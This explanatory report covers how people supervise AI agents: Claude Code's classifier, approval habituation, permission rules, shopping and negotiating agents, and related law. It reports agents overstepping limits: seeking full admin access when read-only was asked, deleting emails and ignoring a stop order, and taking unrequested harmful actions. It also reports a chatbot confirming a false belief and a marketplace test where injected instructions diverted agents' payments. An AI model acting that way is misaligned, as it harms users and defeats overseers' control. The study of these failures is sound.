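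People have to supervise an agent's actions as well as its code, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the finished program. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, at first asked users to approve every command and file change. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* calls this default safe but says it prevented people from starting a large task and walking away. Some users switched off the requests altogether, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as unsafe in most situations.

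In auto mode, a second AI program, the classifier, checks each action before it runs, allowing safe actions and blocking risky ones. When it blocks an action, the agent usually finds another way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user about each action. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans on 14 August 2026, according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, this moved the default from level 5, where the computer acts if the person approves, to roughly level 7, where the computer acts and the person can see what it did.

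### What users do as they gain experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed records from late 2025 and early 2026. Anthropic's later report, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), looked at who makes the decisions in a session. In the table, a turn runs from a user's instruction until the agent stops working.

| Measure | Sample and period | Result |
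|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the user approves every action automatically | Claude Code users who joined after 19 September 2025 | About 20% among people with fewer than 50 sessions; over 40% by 750 sessions |
| Turns that the user interrupts | The same users | 5% after about 10 sessions; around 9% among experienced users |
| Length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeds | All interactive use, October 2025 to January 2026 | Rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 |
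| Decisions that the user makes | About 400,000 sessions by 235,000 people, October 2025 to April 2026 | About 70% of planning decisions; 20% of execution decisions |

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest turns grew smoothly in length, without jumps when Anthropic released new models, so Anthropic thinks that growing trust and more ambitious tasks explain part of the increase. These turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January.

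Users mostly decided what to do and what would count as finished, while the agent decided which files to change and which commands to run. People who understood the task best handed over the most work at a time. An expert's instruction led to about 12 actions, and a novice's to about 5. Experts also succeeded more often, so they don't seem to delegate simply out of carelessness. They may be better at describing what they want and at recognising when they haven't got it.

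These figures cover one company's product, and Anthropic used Claude to classify the decisions and rate people's expertise. Programmers can test an agent's work by running it, but checking an answer in law or medicine can take as much expertise as producing it, so supervision may develop differently in those fields.

### Why people approve without looking

Approving every action gives close control only if people read what they approve. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of requests. Most requests are harmless, so this rate alone is weak evidence that people approve without reading, and the company also tested people with dangerous requests it had planted.

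The study paid 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding task and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command that could not run. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not on what. They refused 143 of the commands (13.6 per cent), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent). Testers caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. They stopped six commands that the classifier would have allowed, so using both checks would have raised the total from 937 to 943.

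Anthropic benefits when customers let its agent work for longer, and the testers weren't protecting their own code. The company also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. The agent did serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

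Other researchers have found similar habits. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose from 27.9 to 42.4 per cent, and the share of reviews in which they asked for changes fell from 11.2 to 5.6 per cent. The code may have improved over that time. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), people who work with software described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review under time pressure.

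Some requests are also hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. The user had turned on automatic approval in 80 of those cases, and the request gave too little information in 31. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains.

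Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67 per cent of other developers. That difference could easily be due to chance. Developers who gave agents more freedom tended to examine requests less closely, and they used no more safeguards than others to compensate. Among developers who knew of security or privacy problems involving agents, 70 per cent often approved actions without close review, compared with 43 per cent of the rest. The developers were volunteers describing their own behaviour, so the exact percentages may not hold for the profession.

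### Where a person can usefully step in

In its February report, Anthropic argued that experienced users still supervised agents, but differently. They approved less and interrupted more. The company said good oversight depends on "being in a position to intervene when it matters".

The interruptions only modestly support this argument. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that experienced users don't interrupt much more often than new ones, about nine times per 100 turns compared with five. Few of these interruptions seem to be rescues. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or corrections (32 per cent), and another 17 per cent of interruptions came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

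An interruption also works only if the user can still undo what the agent has done. Anthropic estimated that irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer, made up 0.8 per cent of nearly a million actions by its business customers' agents. A typical Claude Code session has about four turns of ten actions each. If each action had the same 0.8 per cent chance of being irreversible, a little over a quarter of sessions would include at least one irreversible action.

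However, people lose little control by giving up approvals if they were catching only 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands. They seem to pay more attention when the agent shows them a plan, since they reject 39 per cent of plans but only 3 per cent of requests for single actions. A person can judge a plan to "replace the login page and delete the old customer list" without knowing every command involved. Reviewing the finished changes may also help. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who compared the old and new code line by line were less likely to approve several kinds of risky action.

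A plan can't reveal everything an agent will try. When someone at Anthropic asked Claude for read-only access to billing records, it attempted to use a role with full administrative control, and the classifier detected the mismatch. So for routine work, checking the plan and the result while software checks each action is probably better than approving every command. A user who drops approvals without replacing them has lost control. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that 25 per cent of interactive sessions started with all the checks switched off.

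Auto mode is a further delegation step because it hands part of the checking to software. Anthropic supplies both the agent and the classifier, much as Google runs both the autobidder and the auction, so users have little independent evidence of what the classifier misses. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, but competitive pressure makes that advice harder to follow. The company says that business customers' staff who use auto mode complete about 25 per cent more code changes, though the people who adopted it may already have been more productive.

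*Hedwig* (2026) describes a survey in which programmers wanted strict oversight of some files and actions and much lighter oversight of others. Many discovered their preferences only after working with an agent for a while, so it is hard to write good rules at the start.

### Permission rules written in advance

Share traders learned to set limits before trading began instead of relying on people to catch each bad order. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether ordinary people could similarly protect themselves from an AI agent by setting its permissions in advance.

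In August 2026, 113 Americans who did not work in software supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Of the 18 actions the agent tried to take, 11 were necessary for its tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

One group approved or refused every action. In the second, an AI model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the person. The third group began by setting a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

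| | Approved each action | AI model reviewed first | Wrote rules in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions that went ahead | 40.3% (96 of 238) | 46.1% (142 of 308) | 60.4% (148 of 245) |
| Average time spent | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, the share of unrequested actions blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower among people who wrote rules than among people who decided on each action separately. The rules seldom determined whether the agent could act, because 114 of the 140 told it to ask. When it asked, the people who had written the rules approved 66.8 per cent of the unrequested actions. For instance, 74 per cent let it read their private messages, compared with 35 per cent of those who decided on each action.

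The experiment doesn't explain why. People may have felt that an action had already passed a check because they had written a rule. They also had to write broad rules without knowing what the agent would try. A rule of "never" on spending would have blocked the lounge pass, but also the airport ride that the task required. That can't explain their rules on private information, because 23 of the 35 people chose "ask" even though no task required reading any.

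The AI model correctly referred all seven unrequested actions to people, who approved nearly half of them. If the model had blocked every action it referred, it would have stopped all seven, but also three of the eleven necessary actions.

People don't always mind an action they didn't request. In the group that approved each action, 88 per cent let the agent telephone the airport to confirm a flight. Participants had no real money or messages at stake, and Yan recruited extra people for the rule-writing group after the random assignment had ended. The experiment therefore doesn't show that rules are useless. A spending limit on a trading account works because software enforces it without asking again. Most people in the rule-writing group never wrote a rule of that kind, but they felt about as much in control as the other groups.

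### When people hand over personal decisions

Programmers can run code to see whether it works, but people now also ask AI for help with things that have no similar test, such as a message to a partner or a decision to leave a job. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could lead people to form false beliefs, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values.

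Anthropic summarised how often the potential was severe:

- **False beliefs:** about 1 conversation in 1,300, for example when Claude confirmed a user's theory that the authorities were watching them.
- **Borrowed value judgements:** about 1 in 2,100, when users relied on Claude to decide what was right or wrong.
- **Actions against a person's values:** about 1 in 6,000, when users handed over many personal decisions, such as what to write to a partner.

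Mild cases were much more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70. The potential was moderate or severe in roughly 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 per cent of those about software.

The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred. About 1 conversation in 2,100 contained evidence that a user had adopted a distorted belief and acted on it. About 1 in 5,600 involved a user who had done something that seemed to conflict with their values, such as sending a message drafted by Claude that they later regretted. These figures are probably underestimates, since many people who regret a message won't return to tell Claude.

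Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential positively more often than other conversations. They gave positive ratings less often than average when they appeared to have acted against their own values, but those who had acted on false beliefs stayed satisfied. So satisfaction is a poor measure of control here, as it was in Yan's experiment.

Moderate and severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations that users had chosen to rate. Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether Claude, its users or the kind of people who leave ratings had changed. The study covers one company's consumer product, and the researchers could see only one conversation at a time. Claude classified the conversations, although over 95 per cent of its classifications were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale. The study also doesn't count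 losing a skill as disempowerment in itself, so it leaves out much of what worried Bainbridge.

### Testing whether approval is real

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes that banks check whether staff are really reviewing an agent's actions by measuring how long they take to approve each action, how often they edit or reject one, and whether they catch errors that the bank has planted. If staff approve by reflex, the bank should classify the agent as one that works alone and asks for help, whatever its settings, and apply the stronger safeguards that suit such an agent.

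Each measure can mislead if used alone. An approval after two seconds is suspicious if the document takes a minute to read, but a long delay may only mean that the request sat in a queue. In *Habituation at the Gate*, people took longer over reviews as they gained experience, even though they approved more.

A rejection rate is also hard to interpret without knowing how many of the proposals were wrong. Suppose staff at two insurers each review 1,000 payments proposed by an agent and reject 30. The first insurer's staff caught all 30 wrong payments, while the second's caught only 30 of 200, or 15 per cent. Secretly adding 40 wrong payments at each insurer would reveal the difference, because the first staff would catch about 40 of them and the second about 6.

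Planted errors have to resemble real ones, because staff who learn to recognise the planted ones may catch every test and still miss real mistakes. The firm must also make sure that a planted error never takes effect, even if someone approves it.

The firm should also check that a refusal stops the agent. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection without blocking the action, from a gate, which blocks it. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". It began deleting her emails anyway and didn't stop when she told it to. The agent could fail to follow her instruction because no separate software enforced it.

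### Promotion by evidence and automatic demotion

A firm can also widen an agent's freedom in stages. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) describes an agent that starts by observing. It then drafts work for a person to review in full, later prepares actions that a person must approve, and finally acts alone while software monitors it. It moves through these stages separately for each skill, so a good record at drafting letters doesn't entitle it to issue refunds.

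Before promoting an agent, the firm compares how often people correct it in successive batches of work. The correction rate must be below a set limit and lower than three batches earlier. If the firm can score quality reliably, enough of the work must also pass. A person must then authorise the promotion. The system demotes the agent without authorisation when corrections exceed another limit or the work becomes too unfamiliar.

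For example, the limits might be 4 per cent for promotion and 8 per cent for demotion. If people correct 6, 4, 3 and then 1 of an agent's refund letters in four batches of 50, the correction rate falls from 12 to 2 per cent and a manager may promote the agent. If people later correct 5 letters in a batch, the rate is 10 per cent and the agent returns to the earlier stage at once. It makes sense to demote faster than to promote because an unnecessary demotion wastes some staff time, while a late one could cost customers money.

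Under the promotion rule as written, an agent that never needs correcting would never earn promotion, because it can't improve on its record. More seriously, a low correction rate may mean that reviewers have stopped paying attention. Weber and Taneja recognise this and recommend planting occasional errors. The problem gets worse once the agent works alone, because people no longer see most of its output, so the firm would need to keep checking a random sample. Weber and Taneja's pilot did not test whether the promotion rule is safe. It used only 40 to 60 prompts for each comparison and relied on another AI model to score the answers.

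### How much a clean record proves

Suppose an agent fails with probability *p* on each run, and the runs are independent. The chance that it completes *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95 per cent confidence, set this chance to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

When *n* is large, the solution is close to

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

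| Runs without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 0.99% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |

An agent that fails once in 100 runs has a 4.9 per cent chance of completing 300 without a failure. So 300 clean runs only just rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100. But an agent that fails once in 150 runs would still pass that test 13 per cent of the time. If a firm then gave it 200 tasks a day, it would fail more than once a day on average.

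The calculation also assumes that the agent and its work stay the same. Hsu and colleagues propose that a bank repeat some or all of its tests after a significant change, such as a new model or access to new tools. At 100 runs a week, collecting 3,000 clean runs takes 30 weeks, and the supplier may well have replaced the model by then.

A run counts as clean only if someone would have noticed a failure. Suppose the reviewers catch 13.6 per cent of failures, as the testers did with dangerous commands, and the rest go unnoticed. After 300 runs with no reported failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 7 per cent, or 1 in 14. The firm would need about 2,200 such runs to bring that limit down to 1 in 100.

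## Agents that shop and bargain, 2024 to 2026

Shoppers have been slower than programmers to let an agent finish a job. By late 2026, many people were asking AI what to buy, but very few let it make the purchase. Some large companies have gone further and use agents to negotiate with suppliers.

### One suitcase, bought three ways

Suppose a woman wants a cabin suitcase, and online shops sell 60 that would suit her. She could pick one from a list of search results, ask an AI assistant for a recommendation, or tell an agent to buy one.

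| How she shops | What she sees | What she no longer sees | What she still decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of links | Ten suitcases, some of them paid placements | The other 50, unless she keeps scrolling | What matters to her, which one to buy, whether to pay |
| Recommendation | Three suitcases, with reasons | The other 57, and why the assistant rejected them | Which of the three to buy, whether to pay |
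| Agent that pays | One suitcase, on the receipt | The other 59, including the two runners-up | What to ask for, how much to allow, whether to send it back |

Search results never gave shoppers a neutral view of the market, because sellers could pay for a place near the top. But a shopper looking for a suitcase could scroll down, open another shop's page and notice one she hadn't thought of. In *The Evolution of Digital Search*, Rothschild, Immorlica and colleagues (2026) argue that the options become hidden when an agent chooses for her. The agent may let her inspect them, but she seldom will, because checking every purchase would use up the time the agent saved. She also can't easily see how the agent compared them, such as whether it put lightness ahead of a long guarantee.

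Good recommendations could make the market worse at finding good products. Rothschild and colleagues cite theoretical work in which people who receive apparently good recommendations explore less. If nobody looks beyond the three recommended suitcases, a better one from a new maker gets no sales or reviews, so agents have no reason to recommend it later.

She can usually undo a single purchase by sending the suitcase back. She would have more trouble with a non-refundable flight.

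### What a payment protocol records

If an agent orders a suitcase and the wrong one arrives, the shop and the bank need to know what the buyer authorised. Google's payment protocol for agents, AP2, records this in signed "mandates", as Bansal, Hua and colleagues note in *Magentic Marketplace* (2025). Google developed AP2 with more than 60 organisations, including Mastercard and PayPal.

A mandate states what the buyer permits, and a digital signature shows that nobody has altered it since. She could sign for one particular basket, or sign a set of limits and let the agent shop later. With limits, a purchase might go like this:

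1. She permits her agent to buy one cabin suitcase for up to £150 by Friday, and her phone signs the mandate with a secret key.
2. The agent finds a suitcase for £140 and sends the shop the order and the mandate.
3. The shop or the payment company checks the signature and the limits. If someone has changed £150 to £200, the signature no longer matches the text and the check fails.
4. Each party keeps a copy in case of a dispute.

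Software can refuse a £160 order without asking her again, but the mandate shows only what she allowed, not whether the agent chose well. The £140 purchase complies even if another shop sells the same suitcase for £110. She also has to set the limits before she knows what the agent will find, as people did when they wrote permission rules in Yan's experiment.

### Many shoppers ask AI, but few let it pay

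Americans spent a record $15.6 billion online on Cyber Monday, 30 November 2026, according to Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026). Visits to shopping sites from AI services rose 91 per cent from the year before. On Black Friday, three days earlier, more than half of shoppers used AI to choose what to buy, but agents placed only about one order in 6,150, as Manic (2026) reports in *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday*.

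That is 0.016 per cent of orders. The true share may be higher, because when an agent doesn't identify itself, a shop can mistake it for a person. But it would have to be about 60 times as high to reach 1 per cent.

The use of shopping agents is growing quickly from this small base. *AI shopping traffic quadruples in commercetools Black Week* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that agents' visits to shops using one company's software rose fourfold in a month. Muse, an agent that Meta launched in September, placed 53 per cent of the agent orders counted by the company Forter, according to *Yesterday's Marketing Technology & AI News* (The Agile Brand Guide, 2026). It did so even though Amazon had blocked it within days of its launch.

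Some of the more favourable figures come from companies that sell agents. The Agile Brand Guide's *The First Agentic Holiday Season* (2026) cites Salesforce's finding that brands with their own shopping agents increased sales 69 per cent faster than traditional retailers. Those brands may have been growing faster before they bought the agents.

A simple explanation for why so few people let AI pay is that paying takes little effort. Comparing 60 suitcases might take an hour, while paying for one takes a minute, so an agent that also pays saves little extra time and can make an expensive mistake. Distrust of AI's advice doesn't seem to be the reason. Dynamic Business' *Retailers using AI agents are seeing bigger baskets this Cyber Week* reports that in a Salesforce survey of 501 Australians, 78 per cent trusted the recommendations they got from AI, and 37 per cent had tried a personal AI agent.

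A shopper who buys whatever the assistant lists first has handed over most of the decision, even if she places the order herself. The number of orders that agents place therefore understates how much people delegate.

### A simulated market with agents on both sides

Most shopping agents have to use websites designed for people. Bansal and colleagues, nearly all of them at Microsoft, built Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market in which agents represent both customers and businesses. In one version, each customer wanted one to three dishes from a Mexican restaurant and one or two extras, such as parking or live music. In another, the businesses were contractors. The larger markets had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

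A customer's agent could search for restaurants, exchange messages with their agents, receive offers and pay. The researchers scored each purchase as

utility = value × fit − price

where fit is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 if it doesn't. They set the value at twice the average price of the dishes. If the dishes cost $12 on average, their value is $24. An agent that pays $10 at a restaurant with the required parking scores 14. One that pays $8 at a restaurant without parking scores −8.

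The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and some smaller models that anyone can download. When the agents started with the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini came close to the best possible total. They did worse when they had to find restaurants through a keyword search. Even then, the commercial models beat a simple rule of buying from the cheapest restaurant with the right menu, because they could ask about the extras.

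**More options made the agents' choices worse.** When the search returned 100 results instead of three, customers' total utility fell by 4 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 (with minimal reasoning) and 65 per cent with Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they found. Gemini contacted all of them, but models that contacted more businesses did not generally do better. Bansal and colleagues suspect that long lists led agents to talk to more unsuitable businesses, some of which made the first offers.

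**Every model favoured the first offer it received.** The models chose the first offer between 60 and 100 per cent of the time and hardly ever chose the third. GPT-4.1 was the most balanced, but with contractors it still chose the first offer 60 per cent of the time and the third 13 per cent. In some tests, GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5 took the first offer in every run.

An agent loses nothing by taking the first offer if the others are no better, but it can't know that until they arrive. If buyers' agents take the first offer anyway, a restaurant may gain more by replying a second sooner than by cutting its prices, and its rivals will then have to reply faster too. Share traders fell into a similar race. A marketplace could prevent one among sellers by collecting offers for ten seconds and delivering them together, as in a batch auction.

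**Manipulation worked on some models but not others.** The researchers gave some businesses false descriptions, including invented awards and customer reviews, and warnings of food poisoning at rival restaurants. Other descriptions contained text disguised as instructions to the customer's agent. Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these attempts, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini resisted most of them. With GPT-4o and two of the smaller models, the false instructions often diverted every payment to the dishonest business.

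All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may compare offers better and be harder to fool. The simulated agents also couldn't learn from earlier purchases. A real customer who never got her parking might leave a bad review or switch to another agent.

### When people delegated too little

In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) tested whether people would let AI bargain for them. They had 243 people trade coloured chips in groups of three. The chips were worth different amounts to different players, and nobody knew the others' values. On each turn, one player proposed a trade, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and the other two privately accepted or declined. If both accepted, one of them, picked at random, made the trade. Each game lasted nine turns.

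Every group played three games, each with a different kind of help from the same Google model:

- **Adviser.** It suggested a move, which the player could change or ignore.
- **Coach.** It commented on a move the player had drafted.
- **Delegate.** It made the move itself.

Players could refuse the help on any turn. They liked the adviser best, with 44 per cent preferring it and 19 per cent preferring the delegate, but only the delegate significantly raised a group's total gains.

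The AI's proposals created more value than people's own in all three games. But players using the adviser or the coach often changed or ignored its proposals, usually in favour of something more cautious. Suppose a red chip is worth 10 cents to Ann and 40 cents to Ben, and a green chip is worth 50 cents to both. If Ann gives Ben seven red chips for three green ones, she gains 80 cents and he gains $1.30. If she cautiously trades two red for one green, each gains only 30 cents.

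Players who weren't using the delegates also benefited. Their gains rose by 21.6 per cent because they received better offers. The evidence that players gained by delegating their own moves is weaker, and Zhu and colleagues call it only suggestive.

Most players preferred to keep the decision rather than hand it to the delegate, and their groups missed out on gains, so people do not always delegate too readily. By contrast, the testers in Anthropic's study of Claude Code approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. One possible reason for the difference is that people delegate too much when decisions are dull and too little when they are interesting. Approving commands is repetitive and interrupts other work, while each trade was a new decision about the player's own winnings.

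The incentives also differ from those in the two-insurer example, where a firm that drops human review takes customers from its rival. In the chip game, a player who delegates helps the others, so a player who considers only their own gain may delegate too little.

The result is a limited guide to shopping. The delegate had a clear objective and served no other company, and three short games can't show whether people would forget how to bargain. The players may also have valued making their own decisions, which the chip totals don't measure. Zhu and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the agent acts unless the person vetoes the move within a set time.

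### Bargaining over supply contracts

Companies have a stronger reason to delegate bargaining, because they can't afford to have people negotiate every small contract. Walmart uses Pactum's agents to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers, according to *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026).

Liang and Xu tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba in 9,840 negotiations. A buyer's agent and a seller's agent bargained over the order size and the total price. The buyer knew how strong demand for the product was likely to be, but the seller did not. Both agents had the formulas for their profits.

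The agents reached agreement in 98.9 per cent of negotiations and captured 95.4 per cent of the greatest possible joint profit, before counting the cost of delay. But they took an average of 2.98 rounds, while ideal bargainers would have needed 1.25. If each further round reduces the value of a £100 deal by a tenth, agreement in the third round leaves £81. In the experiment, delay cost between 21 and 34 per cent of the possible profit. Liang and Xu treat this delay cost as a stress test, since software may need only moments for another round.

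The weakest models agreed to a contract that lost money for one side in 19.2 per cent of negotiations. Mid-range models did so in 0.6 per cent, and the best models never did. A firm that uses a weak model could have ordinary software calculate the profit on each contract and block any that would lose money.

No such check would show whether the agent got a good share of the two firms' combined profit. When both sides used OpenAI's models, the buyer got an average of 40 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for Google's models and 70 per cent for Alibaba's Qwen models. When Alibaba's best model acted as the seller against other companies' models, it kept only 27 per cent.

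In an earlier Anthropic experiment, employees let Claude agents trade their belongings, and stronger agents sold for more and bought for less. Liang and Xu found the same pattern among models from one company, but not reliably between companies. A manager who reads only the signed contracts would see a profit on each and might never learn that another model would have made more.

How the agents divided the profit depended most on how patient their instructions made them. A firm that urgently needs parts can tell its agent to bargain as though it could wait. A firm may do better by not telling its own agent the truth, as in the advertising auctions that Kolumbus and Nisan studied. The best level of patience depended on the model and on whether it was buying or selling, so a firm would have to find it by testing.

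Liang and Xu deliberately left out the approval rules and cost databases that companies normally use with such agents. Their results show how the models bargain without these safeguards and do not measure how often Walmart signs a bad contract.

### Whose agent is it?

In these experiments, each agent worked only for its principal. Real shopping agents come from companies that have their own interests, and people disagree about whether buyers will end up stronger or weaker.

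The hopeful view is that agents could lower prices by making search faster. A person who needs five minutes to check each shop may stop after three, so the other shops have little reason to offer her a lower price. An agent could check 50 and ask about things that no website lists. Rothschild and colleagues think agents could also open search to new companies and weaken the few platforms that now control what people find. But faster search might not lower prices much if sellers' pricing software matches every price cut.

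One worry is that platforms will run the agents and use them to steer buyers. Suppose an agent's maker earns a £14 commission on a £140 suitcase and nothing on the same suitcase at £110. The buyer sees only the suitcase that arrives, so she can't tell that the commission influenced the choice. Her agent also learns her sizes, tastes and past orders. If she can't take that record to a rival, she may stay with an agent that costs her money. Platforms have already built agents for advertisers that also serve the platforms' own interests.

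Buyers are more likely to gain from shopping agents if they can use the agent of their choice at any large shop and switch agents without losing their records.

Even a shopping agent that the shop doesn't provide isn't fully under the buyer's control. The AI search company Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an assistant that can shop. Comet runs on the user's computer, but the assistant gets its instructions from Perplexity's servers. Meta's Muse runs on the company's computers, and Meta earns most of its money from advertising.

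### Amazon against Perplexity and Meta

Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity is the main test of whether a shop can keep out a customer's agent. On 31 October 2025, Amazon's lawyer accused Perplexity of refusing to operate openly and told it to stop using its Comet agent in Amazon's store (Kaba, 2025, *Demand to Cease and Desist*). Amazon sued a few days later, arguing that trespass with "code rather than a lockpick" was still unlawful, while Perplexity accused Amazon of bullying (Insurance Journal, 2025).

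In March 2026, a federal judge temporarily barred Perplexity's Comet agent from buying on Amazon, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots* (2026). The judge thought Amazon was likely to win under federal and California anti-hacking laws, but said the question was close.

The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the ban on 4 August. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, explains that the ruling depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers. When a user asks for a product, Comet's assistant sends screenshots of the browser to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions for using the page. Only the browser on the user's computer contacts Amazon. The court therefore held that the user accesses Amazon's computers, using the assistant as a tool. It added that a ruling for Amazon could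 have exposed ordinary users to criminal charges, and that the ban "would impair consumer choice" (quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*, 2026).

The ruling covers only access under the hacking laws and leaves Amazon free to bring other claims, such as breach of contract (WSGR Data Advisor, *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision*, 2026). Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but on 10 September the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

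On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint in the lower court. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that the complaint accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with evidence from Perplexity's own servers. Amazon now relies on contract law, so the court will have to consider whether Amazon's terms of use can keep agents out.

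Amazon had blocked Muse the evening before, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the service. People who sent Muse to shop there saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent was breaking terms they had agreed to. Amazon said Muse did not identify itself and seemed to store customers' login details. Meta had said at the launch that Muse keeps these details in secure storage and cannot see people's passwords or payment methods.

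The August ruling may protect Meta's Muse less than Perplexity's Comet. The court stressed that Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's, but Muse works from Meta's cloud, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026). TechSpot also reports that Amazon is working to block agents from Google and OpenAI.

Amazon compares agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. It has a real security concern, since an agent with a customer's password could do a lot of damage, but it also has a commercial motive. Amazon earned $68 billion from advertising in 2025, and sponsored products are worth less if software does the browsing. In *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, Bishop (2026) describes the dispute as part of a wider fight over who will control the customer relationship.

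If security were the only concern, Amazon could admit agents that identify themselves and pass a security check. Buyers could then use outside agents to compare prices at Amazon and other shops, and Amazon could still remove any agent that misused passwords.

### Selling to agents, and refusing to

Once agents narrow down the options, sellers have to get their products past an agent before a person sees them. Rothschild and colleagues say that firms will need to make their products easy for software to interpret and compare. A suitcase shop should publish exact sizes, weights, delivery dates and return terms, because an agent may skip a case whose width it can't find. As long as agents favour early offers, the shop also needs to answer their questions quickly, which probably means using its own agent. It should set a minimum price for that agent and have separate software enforce it.

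Sellers pay for attention in search results, and Rothschild and colleagues suggest that firms could also subsidise an agent's search. A shopper can see the word "sponsored" beside a link, but she may not notice that a payment influenced which suitcases her assistant recommended.

A shop can still refuse orders from AI agents without losing many sales, because agents place so few. A shop that receives 6,150 orders a month would lose about one. Blocking AI assistants from reading its product pages is riskier, because an assistant that can't read them can recommend another shop, and Salesforce found that one in five shoppers began their Cyber Week shopping with AI. Amazon can take that risk more easily than a small shop because many customers go straight to its site.

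Buyers can still shop without agents, and nearly all of them make the payment themselves. Shopping without an agent could become more expensive if shops offer their best terms only to agents that ask for them. Buyers who want an agent have less freedom, because the shop can decide which agents to admit. On Amazon, for example, they can use the company's own assistant, but Muse can't shop there for them.

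## Rules for keeping people in control of automated markets, 2016 to 2026

When Amazon blocks a shopper's agent or Meta removes a setting that an advertiser relied on, the person affected can do little without the law. Some rules give people a say in a single decision, some settle who pays for what an agent agrees to, and some govern the whole marketplace.

### A say in a single decision

The European Union adopted its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in 2016. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way, such as the refusal of a loan. A company can still automate such a decision if a contract makes this necessary, a law allows it or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to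 intervene and can contest the result.

In the earlier example of two travel insurers, a traveller whose large claim was rejected might use this right to get a human review, even after both insurers had stopped routine checks. The right would not have helped the shop owner who let software choose her suppliers, because Article 22 protects the person a decision is about, not the person who delegated it. It also has little effect on advertising, because European data regulators consider that most targeted advertisements do not affect people significantly enough for it to apply.

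The word "solely" limits the right further. If an employee approves every rejection, the company can argue that the decision was not solely automated. Regulators' guidance says that token approval does not count and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU's highest court ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily. But a rejected customer can't see whether an employee read the file before approving the rejection, so the review can easily become a formality. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR that were still under negotiation in summer 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

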